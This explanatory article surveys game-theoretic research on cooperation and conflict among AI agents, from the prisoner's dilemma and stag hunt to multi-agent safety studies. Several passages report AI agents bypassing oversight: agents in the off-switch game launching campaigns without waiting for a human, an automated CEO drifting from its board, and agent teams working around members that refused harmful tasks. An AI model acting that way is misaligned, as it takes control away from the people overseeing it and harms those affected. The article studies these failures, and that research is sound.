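# Cooperation and conflict among self-interested learning agents

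## What are cooperation, conflict and self-interest among learning agents?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal with little human direction, for example by booking, trading, driving or negotiating. When many people have such agents, what one agent does changes what the others can get. Research on cooperation and conflict among agents takes most of its vocabulary from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, and much of its evidence from experiments in which programs play games with each other. The main question is whether agents with good objectives can still make one another worse off, and what would prevent it.

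*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a low-stakes example in which an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can pick one in the evening and cancel the rest. Suppose two diners in a small town both have such an assistant, and each assistant books as many tables as it can. Neither diner gets the full choice, some tables stand empty because the cancellations come late, and the restaurants start to charge deposits. Both diners would be better off if each assistant booked a single table, but an assistant that holds back on its own only leaves more tables for the other.

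Neither assistant has malfunctioned. Each acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal, and is a faithful agent, meaning that it pursues what its principal wants. Researchers disagree about whether the fault lies in the situation or in each assistant's indifference to the other diner.

### The example dilemma

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for language models, uses a game that reduces the problem to two choices. A player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2. A player who defects loses nothing and gives nothing. If both players start with 1, the four possible results are as follows, with Row's payoff first in each pair.

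| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, and it will be the example throughout. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the game is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker came up with the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess, to explain the idea to psychologists.

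A player is anyone or anything that makes a choice in the game. Its options are its actions, and a strategy is a rule for choosing among them, which may involve chance (for example, cooperating with probability 0.7). The numbers in the table are material payoffs, which measure what a player receives, such as money, points or restaurant tables, regardless of what it cares about. Utility measures how much a player values an outcome, counting everything it cares about. Payoff and utility differ when a player cares about somebody else. If Row values Column's payoff as much as its own, then mutual cooperation is worth 4 to Row, mutual defection 2, and an outcome with one defector 3, so Row does best by cooperating whatever Column does. Row then no longer faces a dilemma, even though the material payoffs are unchanged. Many papers, including *CoopEval*, use "payoff" and "utility" interchangeably,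 which is harmless as long as the players care only about their own payoffs.

Suppose Row cares only about its own winnings, and let *p* be the chance that Column cooperates. Cooperating earns Row 2*p* on average, while defecting earns 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*. Defecting therefore earns exactly 1 more on average, whatever the value of *p*. Game theorists call an action strictly dominant if, like defecting here, it does better than the alternative whatever the other player does. Row needs to know only its own payoffs to choose it, not what Column wants or will do.

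Two rational and selfish players therefore both defect and get 1 each. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. A player that switched to cooperation would drop from 1 to 0. The example dilemma has no other equilibrium. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. A joint move from defection to cooperation is one, since it raises both players from 1 to 2. The outcomes that allow no Pareto improvement form the Pareto frontier. Mutual defection is the only outcome here that is not on the frontier. The two outcomes in which one player exploits the other are on it, because the exploited player cannot get more than 0 unless the exploiter gets less than 3.

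The dilemma is usually introduced with selfish agents, but the argument does not require selfishness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, members of a group who rationally pursue any goals may each achieve less than if they had not done so. Agents acting for two charities could face the payoffs in the table above if the numbers counted the people helped by each charity's own programme. Ordinary trade has the same structure. In the encyclopedia's example, Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose owns a red cap but likes blue better. Each would most like to have two caps, and each decides separately whether to hand a cap over. Keeping the cap is better for Bill whatever Rose does, and the same is true for Rose, so both keep the caps they like less.

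### How far the players' interests clash

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sorts games by whether the players' payoffs rise and fall together. In a common-interest game, whatever is better for one player is better for all. In a zero-sum game such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, so no outcome is better for both players than another, and they have no reason to cooperate. Games between these extremes are mixed-motive games. The example dilemma is a mixed-motive game because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but each would most like to be the only one who defects. It is also a social dilemma, a narrower class of games in which each player gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate than if none do.

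Agents can have similar goals without having a common interest. The two booking assistants may have word-for-word the same instructions, but one still gets what the other loses. Hammond and colleagues therefore use "common interest" only for agents with identical preferences over outcomes, such as members of a team that wins or loses together.

Mixed motives seem to be the normal case. There are 144 different games in which two players have two options each, if games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the four outcomes. Dafoe and colleagues find some common interest in the overwhelming majority of them. This count does not show how often people face each kind of game. Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is rare in real life too, but they do not measure it.

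AI research nevertheless became known for its success in zero-sum games such as backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. Using keywords for a rough measure of this emphasis, Dafoe and colleagues found that machine learning papers directed around 10 to 15% of their citations of multi-agent work to games of pure conflict, against 2% for economics papers. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) offers some practical reasons, among them that such games have a clear winner and that researchers can measure progress by whether the program beat its opponent. There is also a mathematical reason. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player a certain result whatever the opponent does, so a designer can build a strong program without knowing whom it will play. Mixed-motive games give no such guarantee. How well a strategy does in them depends on who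 else is playing, and learning to play Go gives a program no practice in dealing with that.

### Where trust is enough

Cooperation is much easier in some mixed-motive games than in the example dilemma. The best known of these is the stag hunt, which comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who must all stay at their posts to catch a deer while hares run past. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) makes a hare worth 3, whatever the other hunter does, and a successful stag hunt worth 4 to each hunter. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0.

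| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Neither action dominates. If *p* is now the chance that Column hunts stag, then hunting stag is worth 4*p* to Row and hunting hare is worth 3, so Row should hunt stag when *p* is above three quarters. Both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and treats the two actions as equally likely, hunts hare, because hare is worth 3 and stag is worth an expected 2. Skyrms concludes that rational players can reach the better equilibrium, but "they need a measure of trust to do so".

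Even if Row is certain that Column will cooperate in the example dilemma, Row earns 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Certainty removes the fear of being the lone cooperator, but not the temptation to defect. A believable assurance is enough to secure cooperation in a stag hunt, but in the dilemma cooperation also requires a change in the payoffs or in what the players care about.

A stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma can look alike from outside. *Evolution and the Social Contract* (Skyrms, 2009) describes two men in a rowboat. If they sit side by side with one oar each, they are in a stag hunt, because a man who rows alone only turns the boat in circles. If they sit one behind the other with a pair of oars each, either man can bring the boat home by himself. When a hot dinner waits across the lake, each will then row no matter what the other does. Without the dinner, each may prefer to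 let the other do the work, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Somebody who sees only a drifting boat cannot tell whether the men don't trust each other to row or have no reason to.

### What makes a learning agent self-interested

A reinforcement learner is a program that improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to take actions that led to high reward more often. The designer decides what the reward measures. A learner is self-interested if its reward is its own material payoff and does not include the other players' payoffs. It does not have to be greedy or have a concept of itself. The simplest kind is the independent learner, which treats the other agents as part of the environment, although they may be learning at the same time. This makes its task harder, because a good result may be due to another agent's action.

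Self-interested learners can fail to cooperate even when trust would be enough. Skyrms considers a large population of hunters in which the more successful strategy spreads. Hunting hare pays best when nearly everybody does it, so the population returns to it after any small disturbance. With rare random errors added, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare. In a small group whose members also learn whom to hunt with, the stag hunters find each other and prosper, and the rest slowly imitate them, provided that hunters change partners faster than they change strategies.

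Developers build a language-model agent from a model trained to continue text and then to follow instructions. Software around the model gives it a description of the situation, carries out the actions it writes, such as sending a message or placing a bid, and feeds the results back as more text. Tewolde and colleagues point out that researchers have to build a reinforcement learner for one particular set of rules, while a language model can play by almost any rules described in plain English. The model's internal settings usually stay fixed during play, so it learns about an opponent only from the text in its input.

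Self-interest is less clearly defined for a language model than for a reinforcement learner. It may come from a line in the prompt, the instructions given at the start, telling the model to maximise its own points, or from a task that serves only one side, such as getting a customer the lowest price. Training also leaves the model with habits, perhaps a preference for fair splits, that can conflict with the prompt. Defection by a reinforcement learner therefore shows the behaviour that the reward encourages, while defection by a language model told to collect points shows, at least in part, that the model follows instructions.

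### Senses of "good objective"

People who say that an agent has a good objective often mean that it is faithful, which is roughly what AI researchers call alignment. Dafoe and colleagues describe alignment as a vertical problem, with one principal above one agent, and distinguish it from the horizontal problem of several principals whose wishes all count. Complete success at alignment makes a person and their agent a common-interest pair, but it doesn't resolve conflicts between that person and other people. Hammond and colleagues therefore hold that aligning each agent with its own principal is insufficient to prevent conflict.

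Others have in mind a benevolent agent, which gives weight to the welfare of everyone affected. A benevolent booking assistant would consider the other diner's welfare as well as its user's, so its user might like it less.

A third meaning is that the agent follows certain rules, such as never lying. Such rules restrict what the agent does but may not change the outcome. An agent that never lies can defect in the example dilemma without breaking its rule, because the players exchange no messages there. A rule against holding more than one table would immediately end the problem in the restaurants, but someone has to think of it beforehand.

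Actual systems mix these. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the values and conduct the AI company intends for its Claude models. It distinguishes Claude's principals, on whose behalf Claude should act, from other people whose interests Claude should give weight to. In one example, Claude negotiates for one person against another AI agent, possibly a second copy of Claude, that represents someone else. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other party "but without representing their interests in the negotiation". Claude is thus meant to act faithfully for its principal while being honest with the other side and giving its interests some unquantified weight. The company warns that its models may not always behave as intended.

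Anthropic sets a few "hard constraints" for high-stakes behaviour, because bright lines make a model more predictable and easier to test. Otherwise it prefers judgement, because rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. Predictability also helps other players decide whether to cooperate. In Skyrms's stag hunt, a player needs to think the chance that its partner will cooperate is above three quarters before it joins in, and it is easier to be that confident about an agent with a known rule than about one that decides case by case.

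### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of multi-agent systems by whether the agents have the same goal and whether anybody wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure to act together despite sharing a goal. In a small experiment in the report, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on American driving rules, under which drivers pull right for emergency vehicles, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull left. A vision model described road scenes to both. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The researchers chose conflicting rules on purpose, so the result doesn't estimate how often this would happen on real roads, but it shows that agents with the same goal can still block an ambulance. If they have time to communicate,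 one can announce its plan and the other can follow, since neither has a reason to lie. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as models improve, but they don't expect this of conflict and collusion, which more capable agents may make worse.

Conflict, in their usage, is any outcome of a mixed-motive game that lies off the Pareto frontier. Wars, lawsuits and the depletion of a shared fishing ground can all qualify. In the example dilemma, mutual defection counts as conflict. Exploitation does not, however unfair it is, because no other outcome would be better for both players. The definition covers wasteful outcomes, whether or not they involve hostility or injustice. The line between conflict and miscoordination is blurred. Two hunters who settle for hares are, strictly, in conflict because their payoffs are not identical, even though they only lacked confidence in each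 other.

Collusion is cooperation that harms others and that the setting was supposed to rule out, as when competing firms together hold their prices up.

Competition is not a failure in itself. If two agents bid for the last restaurant table in town on behalf of their users, the higher bidder gets it. Both bidders could have gained by agreeing to bid low, but at the restaurant's expense, so whether the outcome is wasteful depends on whose interests are counted. If the restaurant's interests are included, the auction wasted nothing. In markets generally, rivalry between sellers lowers prices for buyers. Competition becomes conflict when rivals use up something they would all rather have kept, as when two agents book every table in town and leave some of them empty.

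## Does conflict come from incentives or from the agents' values?

People who blame incentives for conflict argue that a faithful agent takes on its principal's interests, including those that clash with other people's, as when two diners want the same table. In a social dilemma, an agent that considers only its principal's payoff does better by taking the harmful action, whatever the other agents do. So if every principal uses a faithful agent, all the agents take the harmful action, and every principal gets less than if the agents had cooperated.

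In the example dilemma, neither principal has grounds to blame its own agent, because an agent that cooperated alone would have earned 0 instead of 1. Better alignment does not help either. If each agent cooperated by mistake one time in ten, each principal would lose 0.1 on average from its own agent's mistakes and gain 0.2 from the other agent's, for an average payoff of 1.1. Fixing both agents would lower that payoff to 1.

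Agents do not have to differ in character for conflict to arise. The two booking assistants compete for the same tables even if they are copies of one model with identical instructions. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) instead argues that individuals must differ in personality, values or cognitive capacities for misalignment to emerge among them.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. They could argue that the agents care about more than their principals' payoffs, that the situation is not a social dilemma, or that it stops being one once the agents can make agreements. It helps to define "incentives" before considering these objections, because the word has two meanings and the claim that incentives cause conflict changes depending on which is used.

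### Two meanings of "incentives"

If incentives are material payoffs, whether they produce conflict depends partly on the agents' values. Values can change which game the agents are playing, as in the example dilemma when Row cares as much about Column's payoff as about its own.

If incentives are utilities, the claim that conflict comes from incentives is true but nearly trivial. Utilities already include the players' values, so attributing conflict to incentives partly means attributing it to values. This reading is still useful because it shows that benevolence does not rule out conflict. Two benevolent agents that disagree about what is good for people can have utilities with the same structure as those in the example dilemma.

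The remaining factual question is whether payoffs or values account for most of the difference in how agents behave, within the range of values that developers and customers will give them. Someone who blames incentives expects that range to be narrow, because people want agents that work for them. From here on, "incentives" means material payoffs.

### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) applies this kind of thinking to a whole economy. Critch, an AI researcher, imagines that competing software companies sell assistants that can do a manager's job. Companies that are slow to automate fall behind, so nearly all automate. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Their goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to prove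 in court that they harm anyone, and regulators lose track of what they do. By the time people realise that the companies are not preserving human life, everyone depends on them too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate too and governments demand regular reports, but countries with strict rules lose business to countries with lax ones and eventually loosen their rules. Critch calls such a process robust and agent-agnostic, and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If somebody distracts one of the walkers, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The group still arrives even if different people lead at different times. Thomas Krendl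 Gilbert, who contributed to the idea and comments as tkgilbert, says that roles and market structure explain such outcomes better than the conduct of particular firms.

If that is right, making one company's AI safe, or shutting it down, will not avert the disaster, because another company will take its place. Changing the direction of the whole group may even be easier, just as it can be easier to talk all the walkers out of the restaurant than just one. But Critch regards explanations based on agents and on processes as complementary, like chemistry and biology, and would like both to give the agents strong preferences against human extinction and to reduce the competitive pressure. His three versions illustrate the idea but are not evidence that the outcome is robust, since he wrote them all to end the same way.

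Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the story depends on badly aligned AI. He asked why each company would more or less maximise production, as it does in the story, if its AI served the shareholders. A company with faithful AI, he argued, would also automate, join the trading network and produce as efficiently as its rivals. Competition therefore explains why the companies produce and invest so much, but not why the proceeds never reach the shareholders. When oxygen ran short, a faithful AI would work as hard to secure it for the shareholders as other machines work to secure electricity. And if all the companies were heading for an outcome that none of them wanted, a faithful chief executive could explain this to the board and ask for help.

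Christiano also doubted that companies that spend something on people would lose out quickly. In his example, most of the economy saves 99% of its income and one owner saves 95%. He estimated that this owner's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown ten-thousandfold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the fraction saved, the loss is nearer a third, which makes his point slightly stronger. He thought war and insecure property were more likely to do serious harm than this slow competition, and that people worried about those risks should think about treaties.

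Critch answered by describing how a faithful AI could drift from its board's wishes. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to carry on without meeting. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, and Critch pointed to antitrust law as one obstacle. He also insisted that alignment comes in degrees, and that even a near-perfect score of 0.9999 becomes practically zero when multiplied by itself a million times.

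The boards in this account face a social dilemma in which keeping the meetings is cooperation and dropping them is defection. Each board drops them whatever the others do. Christiano did not accept that the AI in the account was still aligned. He saw a standard example of misalignment in a system that keeps its principal content from day to day while drifting away from what the principal wants. But he agreed that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining.

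Christiano and Critch agreed on more than it first seemed. Neither thought that faithful agents must lead to disaster, and both thought a bargain could prevent it. They disagreed about how much a company gives up by staying answerable to people. Christiano thought it gives up very little unless alignment turns out to be hard. Critch thought ruthless companies could gain a large advantage early on, before anyone had negotiated limits. One commenter suggested that the dispute depended on how much work it takes to check an AI. On this view, if a few people can check it in a couple of days of meetings, an unchecked AI has drifted only a little, but if checking takes as much work as the original training, the AI was never very well aligned.

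Another commenter argued that governments would step in, because a handful of powerful states already regulate companies for much weaker reasons than preventing human extinction, and faithful AI advisers would warn their leaders. Critch was less confident. In 2021, his personal estimate of the chance that two or more cultures would race each other into human extinction this century was at least 10%, compared with about 3% at most for a takeover by a single power. He said both estimates had fallen over the previous three years.

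### What a faithful agent also needs

It is puzzling that capable agents would fail to make a bargain that leaves them all better off. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton raises this puzzle for AGIs, meaning AI systems with broad abilities at or above human level. Rational agents would seem to have strong reason to avoid what he calls costly conflict, which is conflict in the sense used here.

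In a companion post, Clifton and co-authors ask whether intent alignment, their term for faithfulness, is enough. They call a conflict unendorsed if the principal, on reflection, would not have approved of it at the time of deployment. A conflict can therefore be unendorsed even if the principal agrees to it once a crisis has begun.

Intent-aligned agents can end up in an unendorsed conflict only if an agent lacks a skill that cooperation requires or misunderstands what its principal wants in such situations. Even then, the agent can prevent the damage by consulting its principal in time.

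Suppose an agent negotiating a supply contract threatens to walk away unless its side gets 60% of the profit. The supplier's agent has just made the same threat, and the deal collapses. The agent may have lacked the skill to foresee the other's move. It may not have known that its principal would rather accept a poor deal than lose an old supplier, which Clifton and co-authors would call an object-level preference. Or it may not have known its principal's preference about how to approach bargaining, which was to think carefully before making any threats. Asking its principal would have helped with the last two problems, but not if the exchange took only a second or if the agent had sincerely assured its principal that the threat was safe.

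In another of Critch's stories, two countries set up systems to detect attacks and promise to retaliate with everything they have. One system malfunctions and everyone dies, whether the systems launch the weapons themselves or human officers act on the false alarm. A commenter adapted this story to agents that faithfully serve their principals. Military AIs that are worse at strategy than their principals believe recommend automatic threats in good faith, the leaders agree, and the war then moves too fast for anyone to stop. A sceptic replied that leaders were unlikely to hand over irreversible control to systems that could not foresee such a disaster. The commenter answered that leaders might trust a system here because it had done well elsewhere, and that governments have relied on overconfident military bureaucracies before. In this scenario, war breaks out even though nobody's values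 are at fault, but the exchange doesn't settle how likely it is.

Clifton and co-authors accept the objection that much of this research could wait until faithful AI systems can help with it. They still want people to work out in advance how to use such systems, because an agent could make a bad and irreversible commitment early on. They also leave aside conflicts that the principals want. If two governments intend to fight each other, agents that understand them perfectly will help them fight effectively.

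These skills don't help in a single round of the example dilemma without messages or contracts. If the principal cares only about the payoff, an agent that understands the principal completely will still defect. Skill at cooperation matters when the agents can do more than make separate choices.

### Information, communication and commitment

Some researchers conclude that conflict requires opposed interests, but that opposed interests don't explain why it happens. Buyers and sellers have opposed interests, for example, yet they usually agree on a price. An explanation has to show why the parties miss an outcome they both prefer. The textbook AI Safety Book gives two reasons from bargaining theory: one side may be unable to make a promise the other can rely on, or the sides may not know how much they would lose in a fight and who would win it.

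In the example dilemma, the players fail to cooperate because they cannot commit to it. Suppose two selfish players can sign a contract that obliges both to cooperate, but takes effect only if both sign. If both sign, each gets 2. If either refuses, they play the original game and each gets 1. Signing therefore never leaves a player worse off, and both sign, even though they care about each other no more than before and the payoff for each pair of actions is the same.

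Somebody who blames incentives could reply that the contract is just another change of incentives, and in a sense it is, because it changes what a player can expect from signing. But it does so without fines, rewards or a different payoff table, and it would be useless to a player who could not tell whether the other had signed. The positions therefore lead to different predictions about what happens when somebody replaces the agents or changes the rules.

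| What mainly causes conflict | New agents, same rules | Same agents, new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Little changes if the new agents also serve only their principals | Conflict falls when it stops paying |
| Values | Benevolent agents cooperate where faithful ones fought | Selfish agents look for ways round the rules, and benevolent agents hardly need them |
| Information and commitment | Conflict falls if others can predict the new agents or rely on their promises | Conflict falls when agents can check facts or make binding deals, even at the same payoffs |

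Experiments can test these predictions, but a simple comparison may mislead. If two language models behave differently in the same game, one of them may have misunderstood it. If a new rule makes selfish agents cooperate, the rule was enough, but better values might have worked too. The fairest test changes both the incentives and the agents' values in the same game and compares the effects. Any effect of values could also disappear over time if customers or markets keep choosing the agents that win.

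### Whether good behaviour carries over to groups

Giving agents good values can prevent conflict only if they still behave well in groups. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that a group often lacks the safety properties of its individual members. Two studies from 2026 examine this problem directly, one with mathematics and one with language models.

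Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, study corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct or stop it. They start with a single agent that does not know whether its plan is good. It can go ahead, switch itself off, or wait for a human who knows the plan's true worth, *u*, and either approves or stops it. Going ahead is worth the average of *u*, and switching off is worth 0. If the human never makes a mistake, waiting is worth the average of *u* with every negative value replaced by 0, because the human stops the plan whenever *u* is negative. That is never less than the value of going ahead or switching off, so the agent has no reason not to wait.

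Real people make mistakes, so in the model the human approves with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*u*/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If the agent's belief about *u* follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits exactly when μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β. The agent goes ahead without waiting if it is sure enough of its plan or doubtful enough of the human.

Now a firm has two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager who can stop either campaign. Both σ and β are 1, so an agent on its own waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the result is 40% of the first campaign's worth plus 60% of the second's. With the other campaign off, each agent prefers waiting, which it values at 0.49, to launching, which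 it values at 0.48. With both in play, the only pure-strategy equilibrium is for both to launch without asking, because an agent that waits would let the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. Yet by their own estimates, both agents would do better if both waited (0.39 and 0.40) than if both launched (−0.10 and 0.10).

The agents and the manager in this game all receive the same payoff, and the agents differ only in what they believe about the campaigns. The failure is therefore miscoordination rather than conflict, and information explains it better than incentives or values do. A conversation might fix it, but the model does not allow one.

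Agrawal and colleagues also prove that if the worth of two actions together is the sum of their separate worths, agents that wait on their own also wait in a group. A small departure from this condition can change the outcome. For example, an agent that expects 0.4 from its action would wait. If doing both actions adds a bonus of 0.15, the agent expects its action to contribute 0.55 when the other agent acts, and it no longer waits. The advertising example is also sensitive to small changes, since each agent starts only 0.02 below the point where it would stop waiting even on its own. The proof shows that agents that are corrigible alone can fail to be corrigible in a group, but it doesn't show how often this will happen.

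An earlier draft has a simpler example in which two countries' AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. If both wait for their governments, each gets a payoff of 6. If both act immediately, each gets 3, and if only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Agrawal and colleagues point out that there are two equilibria, one where both wait and one where both act. This is a stag hunt, in which a system should wait if it thinks the chance that the other will wait is above one third. A system can therefore act without waiting for its government, even if it has not become less corrigible, because it thinks the other is likely to act.

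*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single language models with teams of the same model on 12 tasks in which the profitable answer was often harmful. In ten tasks, an imaginary consultancy advised a client in scenarios taken from real enforcement actions by US federal agencies. In the other two, a software team wrote a program, such as one that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis when treatment costs eight times as much as discharge.

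On average, the teams did better than single agents on the business goal but worse on ethics. In the consulting tasks, a language model graded ethics from 1 to 7 using a rubric adapted from Claude's constitution. With Claude Opus 4.1, an older Anthropic model, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often and refusals receive perfect ethics scores, but a gap of 2.27 points remained when refusals were excluded. On a task about painkiller sales, single agents scored 5.16 and teams 3.42. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also found the gap. Shen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, do not claim that every model would show it.

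They trace the gap to how the teams divided the work. Agents with a narrow sub-task overlooked the ethical limits on the whole task. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on, so its objection rarely reached the final proposal. Adding a review step did not close the gap.

This bears on what individual values can achieve, but it is not conflict between agents, because the members of a team were not rivals and the harm would have fallen on patients and customers. The model and the business goal were the same in both conditions, so neither the model's training nor the payoff from success can explain the difference. The organisation determined which agents saw the whole problem, and it let the willing agents work around the unwilling ones.

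## How much must an agent care about others before it cooperates?

One simple way to measure how much a player cares about another is to define its utility as its own material payoff plus λ (lambda) times the other player's. A selfish player has a λ of 0, while a fully benevolent player has a λ of 1 because it values the other's payoff as much as its own.

In the example dilemma, mutual cooperation is then worth 2 + 2λ to Row and mutual defection 1 + λ. Defecting alone is worth 3, since Column gets nothing, and cooperating alone is worth 3λ. If Column cooperates, Row does at least as well by cooperating when 2 + 2λ ≥ 3, which means λ ≥ 1/2. If Column defects, the condition is 3λ ≥ 1 + λ, which also means λ ≥ 1/2. Row is indifferent at λ = 1/2, and above that cooperation is strictly dominant.

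The threshold is 1/2 because cooperating lowers Row's payoff by 1 and raises Column's by 2. If it lowered Row's payoff by *c* and raised Column's by *b*, Row would need a λ above *c*/*b*. A booking assistant that holds six spare tables gives its user slightly more choice but may ruin the other diner's evening, so a λ far below 1/2 would be enough for it to release them. In the example dilemma, though, an agent with a λ of 0.4 defects exactly as often as a selfish one. Anthropic's constitution doesn't specify a numerical weight that Claude should give to people it does not represent, so it leaves open how Claude should play such a game.

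Some dilemmas have more than one threshold. Suppose a lone defector got 3.5 instead of 3. Row would need a λ of 0.75 to cooperate with a cooperator, but only 0.4 to cooperate with a defector. Two players with a λ of 0.5 would then care enough about each other to rule out mutual defection, but not enough to sustain mutual cooperation. In each of the two equilibria, one player would cooperate and the other would exploit it.

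### One benevolent agent among selfish ones

When a fully benevolent agent meets a selfish one in the example dilemma, the benevolent agent cooperates and receives 0, while the selfish agent defects and receives 3. The benevolent agent does not regret this outcome, because it values the players' total payoff, which is 3 in this case and only 2 under mutual defection. The outcome is also not a conflict in the sense used here. But the benevolent agent's principal is worse off, since it would have received 1 from a selfish agent. A λ of 0.51 is enough to cause the same loss.

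The payoffs of the example dilemma recur when two principals each choose an agent before the game. If both choose benevolent agents, each principal gets 2. If both choose selfish ones, each gets 1. If they choose differently, the principal with the selfish agent gets 3 and the other gets 0. Principals who care only about their own results will therefore choose selfish agents. With benevolent agents available, the principals face the dilemma instead of their agents, which is one reason to ask whether caring agents would survive in a market.

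### When everyone is benevolent

Two fully benevolent agents have the same objective, because both want the largest total payoff. In the example dilemma, mutual cooperation produces that total, so the dilemma disappears.

Other games remain somewhat difficult even when the agents are benevolent. Suppose two benevolent assistants are each looking for a restaurant table for a diner, only one table is left in town, and both know that either diner would enjoy it equally. Each is willing to leave it to the other. If both do, the table stays empty, and if both try to book it, their requests may conflict. They share a goal but still need a way to decide which of them should book the table.

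In Skyrms's stag hunt, a selfish hunter hunts stag only if it thinks its partner will do so with probability above 3/4. If the hunter also gives weight λ to its partner's payoff, the threshold falls to 3/(4(1 + λ)), which is 3/8 for a fully benevolent hunter (λ = 1). Concern for others therefore makes it easier for the two to end up hunting stag together. But both hunting hare remains an equilibrium. Even a benevolent hunter will hunt hare if it is sure its partner will, because going after the stag alone would help neither of them.

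### How concern for others can make things worse

Bernheim and Stark (1988) argued in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* that altruism can backfire, because altruists invite exploitation and have trouble enforcing agreements when they are reluctant to punish betrayal. An altruist may also do something undesirable to discourage later exploitation, which can leave everybody worse off.

With the payoffs from the example dilemma, suppose Row and Column start a joint venture that pays each of them 2 if Column keeps its side of the agreement. If Column breaks the agreement, Row can walk out, which leaves each with 1, or carry on, which gives Row 0 and Column 3. A selfish Row would walk out. Column foresees this and keeps the agreement, so both get 2. A fully benevolent Row, which values the sum of both payoffs, would carry on, because that gives a total of 3 instead of 2. Column foresees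 this too and breaks the agreement. Row's benevolence therefore reduces the total from 4 to 3, which is a worse outcome even by benevolent standards.

Suppose Row can also choose, at the start, a smaller venture that needs no promises and gives each player 1.75. A benevolent Row prefers this venture because its total of 3.5 is more than the 3 Row expects from the larger one. Each player then gets 1.75 instead of the 2 they would have got if Row had been selfish.

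Whether an altruist does better moving before or after the selfish players depends on the situation. In *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*, Dijkstra (2002) models one altruist and several selfish agents, and finds that an altruist who moves last gets the outcome she wants only if no selfish agent can manipulate the price of his own payoff. That price is roughly what she must give up to make him better off. When she cannot get the outcome she wants, the result is also inefficient.

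Altruism can also make outcomes worse when nobody is selfish. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*, studied players who choose among shared resources, such as roads, that get slower as more players use them. They found that even partial altruism generally makes the system perform worse.

Two drivers who care about each other can get stuck with longer trips than two selfish drivers. Suppose the North and South roads each take 10 minutes for every car on them. Ann can take the South road straight to work, or the North road and then a lane that adds 15 minutes. Ben can take the North road straight to work, or the South road and then a similar lane. Both currently take the long way, which takes 25 minutes. If Ann alone switches to the South road, she shares it with Ben, so her trip falls to 20 minutes and his rises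 to 35. If she is selfish, she switches anyway, Ben then takes the North road, and both arrive in 10 minutes. But if λ, the weight she gives Ben's time relative to her own, is above 1/2, she won't save 5 minutes by adding 10 to his trip. Ben reasons the same way, so both trips stay at 25 minutes.

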